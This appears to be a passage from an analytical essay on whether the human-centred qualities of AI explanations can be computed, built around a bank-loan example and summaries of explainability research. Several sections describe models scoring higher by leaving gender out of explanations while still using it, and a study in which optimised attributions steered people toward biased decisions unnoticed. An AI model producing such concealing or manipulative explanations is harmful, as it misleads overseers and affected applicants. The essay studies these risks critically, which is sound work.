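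Stradiotti and colleagues tested how well a program can learn which explanations people approve of. They collected ratings of 1,050 explanations for a model that estimates the chance of a football shot becoming a goal. Five people rated their agreement with each explanation. The researchers excluded careless participants, which left 149 people, and dropped explanations on which raters disagreed strongly. Even then, their program ranked an approved explanation above a disapproved one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was significantly better than the other methods they tried, but a model trained to raise such an inaccurate score would have many ways to do so without producing explanations people approve of.

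Their system uses the score to filter explanations, not to train them. When the score is low, it withholds both the prediction and the explanation and passes the case to a person. The difference matters when an explanation reveals a fault in the model. In some of their simulated tests, an explanation counted as implausible if it gave weight to features the model should not use, some of which they chose for reasons of fairness. A bank using such a score as a filter would send an application to an officer if the explanation showed that the loan model had relied on gender. If the bank used the score as a training reward instead, the model could score higher by leaving gender out of the explanation while still using it in the decision.

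## Whether human-centred properties can be reduced to computational ones

A program that predicts how people will respond to an explanation blurs the line between the two kinds of property. The bank can run it without asking anyone, just as it can run a formula for compactness. If such programs became accurate enough, the line might vanish. The argument that it would has four steps:

1. How well an explanation works depends on the explanation, the model, the reader and the task. A human-centred property is therefore a function of these four things.
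2. A computer can learn to predict people's responses well enough to calculate that function.
3. If a computer can calculate a function, it can search for explanations that maximise it.
4. So calling a property human-centred only means that nobody has learned to calculate it yet.

### Whose goal the function measures

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, write human-centred properties as functions of this kind. Each is an average, over a chosen population of readers and AI systems, of a score for what happens after someone uses the explanation. The score might be the accuracy of a model that an engineer has repaired, or a student's mark in a quiz. For explanations that recommend an action, such as how to get a loan next time, the function is

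M(E) = average of (follows × benefit)

Here "follows" is 1 if the reader takes the advice and 0 if not. Kenny and colleagues note that the benefit can include the interest the bank earns as well as the money the applicant receives. Suppose the bank can give refused applicants one of two pieces of advice:

| Advice | Applicants who follow it | Benefit to each who follows | Benefit to the bank from each |
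|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a smaller loan | 60% | €500 | €200 |
| Reapply later for a larger one | 40% | €600 | €900 |

The applicant gains €300 from the smaller loan and €240 from the larger one, while the bank gains €120 from the smaller loan and €360 from the larger one. The smaller loan is better if only the applicant's benefit counts, but the larger loan is better if only the bank's benefit counts or if the two benefits are added together.

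In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this conflict is typical of situations where explanations are legally required. A company that makes a diagnostic tool wants doctors to understand it, whereas a bank that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation that nobody can use against it. Methods such as LIME and SHAP leave so many choices open that the bank can pick a suitable result without anyone noticing. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the only way to deny the bank this discretion is to forbid black-box models for such decisions.

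A defender of the reduction can reply that there is one function for the applicant and another for the bank, and that a regulator can order the bank to use the applicant's. That seems right, but someone must still decide whose function to use before anything can be optimised.

A harder objection comes from incompleteness, which Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish from uncertainty and give as the reason for wanting explanations at all. If the bank doesn't know how often part-time workers default, it can estimate the rate and calculate a margin of error. If nobody has considered that the model might treat part-time workers unfairly, no margin of error covers the omission, and no score for the compliance officer's task can count it. The bank could add each concern to the score once somebody notices it, but the score would always lag behind the people reading the explanations.

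### Readers who differ and learn

Computers can already predict people to some extent. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,000 people in depth and built a simulation of each one. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

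For explanations, the evidence is weaker. Kenny and colleagues gave 14 language models adapted versions of five earlier experiments on people. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. But three of the experiments compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three conditions scores 0.5 or more half the time. In the experiment on refused loan applicants, the score measured how far a model's willingness to follow a plan fell as the plan demanded larger changes, rather than comparing models with people directly. People's willingness correlated only moderately with the size of the changes, so a model that scored 0.76 was not necessarily more like them than one that scored 0.5. More capable models did not reliably score higher. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71, while the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 0.88.

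A simulated user can rank explanations correctly even when its averages are far from the true values. Kenny and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this for any two explanations: the simulated user's errors on them must differ by less than the true gap. Suppose officers catch 60% of improper uses of gender with explanation A and 54% with B, a gap of 6 points. If the simulated user's predictions are 20 points too high for A and 28 too high for B, the errors differ by 8 points, and it wrongly ranks B above A.

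Readers also differ from one another. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) reviews evidence that people vary systematically in how much they rely on precise detail and how much on the gist, and recommends tailoring a system's output to types of user. The obvious reply to the objection is to model each group separately, which helps only if the predictor is about equally good for every group. Suppose 60% of fluent readers and 50% of less fluent ones understand a refusal notice, and the two groups are the same size. A predictor that gives 57% and 53% gets the overall average right and is only 3 points off for each group, but it understates the gap between them as 4 points instead of 10.

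Hullman and colleagues warn about errors of this kind. In a simulation they cite, a language model's labels were 90% accurate, but an analysis using them had a bias of about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. They also cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced main effects much less often when the topic was socially sensitive, such as race or gender (42% of the time, down from 77%). A bank asking how its officers will respond to evidence of discrimination is asking about such a topic.

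People also read explanations differently as they gain experience. A compliance officer who has read 500 attributions may have learned to go straight to the entry for gender, or to stop checking it because it is always near zero. A predictor could in principle take her history as an input, but it would need data from people who had used that type of explanation for months, and no such data exist for a new type.

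Hullman and colleagues recommend correcting the predictions with fresh human data:

corrected average = average prediction + average of (response − prediction) among the people tested

Suppose the predictor predicts that 70% of 10,000 applicants will understand a notice. The bank tests a random sample of 200 and finds that 58% understand it, while the prediction for those 200 was 68%. The prediction was 10 percentage points too high for the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 60%. Under stated assumptions, this correction removes the bias, and it can give a more precise estimate than the sample of 200 alone. People's responses may well be predictable enough for many purposes, as long as someone keeps measuring them.

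### Explanations the predictor has never seen

A predictor can be accurate on ordinary explanations and fail on optimised ones, even if the readers haven't changed. Suppose that in the bank's records, the attributions that mentioned gender were also the longest. Officers caught more discrimination with them, and a predictor could learn this equally well from the length or from the entry for gender. Either way, it would make the same predictions on past attributions. But if it had learned from length, an optimiser using it would produce long attributions that leave out gender. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the same limit for concepts inside language models. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes can't separate them.

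Explanations optimised against a predictor can nevertheless have the intended effect on real people. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, recorded how 272 people responded to attributions in four tasks, such as guessing whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Some attributions had randomly hidden or exaggerated entries, so the data covered unusual explanations too. For each task, they trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions, and it was right 65% to 79% of the time. The network was given no information about who was deciding or what they had seen before.

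Li and Yin then searched for attributions that would lead the network to predict a chosen decision, and tested them on new participants. When the target was a more accurate decision, people were significantly more accurate than with LIME or SHAP in three of the four tasks. When the target was a biased decision, such as a high income for every man and a low one for every woman, people's decisions became significantly less fair, again in three of the tasks. Participants did not rate the altered attributions as significantly less transparent or useful than the ordinary ones in either case.

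This is the best evidence for the third step of the argument, but it is also a reason to worry about that step. The search started from random numbers and had no access to the model that the attributions were supposed to explain. Its only constraint was that the attributions had to sum to a number with the same sign as the model's recommendation. Measured by decision accuracy, the resulting attributions were better explanations than SHAP's, but a compliance officer could not have learned from them whether the model used gender. If the bank wants her to be able to learn that, it has to include this requirement in the objective.

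Where optimised explanations do begin to fool the predictor, the bank can test them on people, retrain the predictor on the results and continue. Work on language models trained for approval suggests how far this helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives a formula for the true quality reached after k rounds of retraining:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Here d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β are constants. Retraining adds βd log k, so going from ten rounds to twenty adds only as much as going from one to two. It does not change α, so the error that comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores remains. The formula rests on simplifying assumptions and must fail for very large k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found a similar pattern in experiments on a benchmark that simulates human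 feedback. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but the gains became smaller. Retraining is a good reply to the objection, but it requires repeated tests on people.

### Interpretability defined by symmetries

A different way to carry out the reduction is to skip prediction and define what makes a model understandable. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, propose this in a position paper from January. A symmetry is a transformation that preserves some structure, as rotation preserves a circle. They hypothesise that four are enough:

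- Inference equivariance: the user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
- Information invariance: a much smaller summary of the input keeps everything relevant to the output.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's variables mean the same as the user's words.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models.

In the notation used earlier for mental models, inference equivariance requires

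h(τ(x)) = τ′(f(x)) for every input x

where τ translates inputs into the user's terms and τ′ does the same for outputs. Predicting in one's own terms must give the same result as running the model and translating its answer. Nobody can check this input by input for a large model. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. (The paper puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is wrong, but it is still hopelessly many.) The other three symmetries are there to make the check manageable and to ensure that the user understands more than the outputs.

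The definition excludes a lot, including standard feature attribution, which fails information invariance because it works on the original inputs and doesn't guarantee a smaller summary. That objection is sensible for images but less convincing for a loan model with six features, where there is little to summarise.

Barbiero and colleagues answer three alternative views. The first is that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability is possible, because interpretability depends on the user and the task. They reply that three of their symmetries already refer to a particular user. The second is that symmetries may not capture everything, and they reply that researchers can add more. The drawback of this reply is that a theory that can always take on another principle is hard to refute. The third is that the mathematics will put people off, and they reply that simple examples convey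 each idea.

The first reply matters most for the reduction, but it makes interpretability depend on the user's mental models. In one of the paper's examples, a model tends to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A student who can only think in terms of adding up separate effects cannot represent this model, while a researcher with a richer set of mental models can, so it is interpretable only to the researcher. The paper takes each user's set of possible mental models as given, but in practice someone has to find out what the set contains. Any adult can in principle follow a sum of eight amounts, yet the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that such sums lie outside many people's set, which nobody could have known without testing them.

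In a June follow-up, *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) turn such principles into constraints that can be measured by a computer, added to the training loss or built into a model's architecture. They report that language models built this way perform as well as ordinary ones of the same kind. But the principles are explicitly derived from a description of the target user, and replacing that description gives a different theory, "much as changing Euclid's postulates yields different geometries". The constraints could help the bank, because a loan model is easier to audit if its output provably depends only on a list of agreed concepts, but the applicant and the officer would still need different lists.

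### Properties as hypotheses about a task

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (July 2026), also calls for precise definitions, but starts from what someone wants to do. The researchers used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

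They propose to treat properties such as stability and sparsity as hypotheses, and to accept a formula when experiments show that it predicts how well people do a particular task. The bank could give officers attributions with different amounts of error in the entry for gender and count the improper decisions they catch. If the count falls as the error grows, the bank can use that error to screen new methods for this task, though not for writing notices to applicants. This is a modest reduction, made one task at a time, and Moshkovitz and colleagues say it cannot fully replace evaluation with people.

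They consider the objection that deep learning succeeded with methods first and theory later, so explainability might do the same. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in measurably better predictions, and that explainability has no such signal. The conflicts between faithfulness metrics on the same model support this reply. Over three quarters of their respondents did say that explanations had helped at least moderately, but satisfied users may have been more likely to answer. Earlier research also found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

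Others treat people's performance as the final test of an explanation, in line with the application-grounded evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calculates upper bounds on how much an explanation could improve a decision, but separately defines its behavioural value as the effect of giving it to human decision-makers. The two can differ widely. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

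This position still allows a good deal of prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves suggested recording how well people perform on many tasks with many methods, then using machine learning to predict which methods would suit a new task. A test on people doesn't settle everything either. To count the improper uses of gender that officers catch, the bank must first know which decisions were improper, and in real applications it usually doesn't.

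### What is left when every prediction is right

Suppose all the technical objections fail, and the bank has a program that predicts perfectly how any reader will respond to any explanation. The bank is choosing between two refusal notices. Among fluent readers, who make up 80% of applicants, 90% will understand notice A and 78% will understand notice B. Among the rest, 40% will understand A and 70% will understand B. A is better on average, since 80% of all applicants will understand it, compared with about 76% for B. If the bank cares most about the group it serves worst, B is much better. The program's predictions don't settle which of these criteria the bank should use.

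The same goes for errors. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 decisions, 100 improperly used gender. With one explanation, officers will catch 90 of these and wrongly flag 300 proper decisions. With another, they will catch 70 and wrongly flag 50. The first explanation catches 20 more cases but adds 250 false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing a case of discrimination is worse than 12.5 false alarms. Predicting the officers' behaviour cannot settle whether it is.

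The program could also learn to predict what the bank's managers, the applicants or the public would choose, but their choices would probably differ, so someone would have to decide whose to follow. Even if the program correctly predicted what a regulator would permit, the regulator would still have to give permission.

Computational properties also depend on human choices. Faithfulness needs a baseline and homogeneity needs a list of groups, and people have to choose both. The fourth step of the argument may therefore be largely right about the properties themselves. Much of what now requires a user study could become a calculation, with regular tests on people to check that it remained accurate. It doesn't follow that the bank could then leave the explanation to an optimiser, because somebody would still have to decide what the explanation was for, and the applicants and officers would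 have to rely on that decision.
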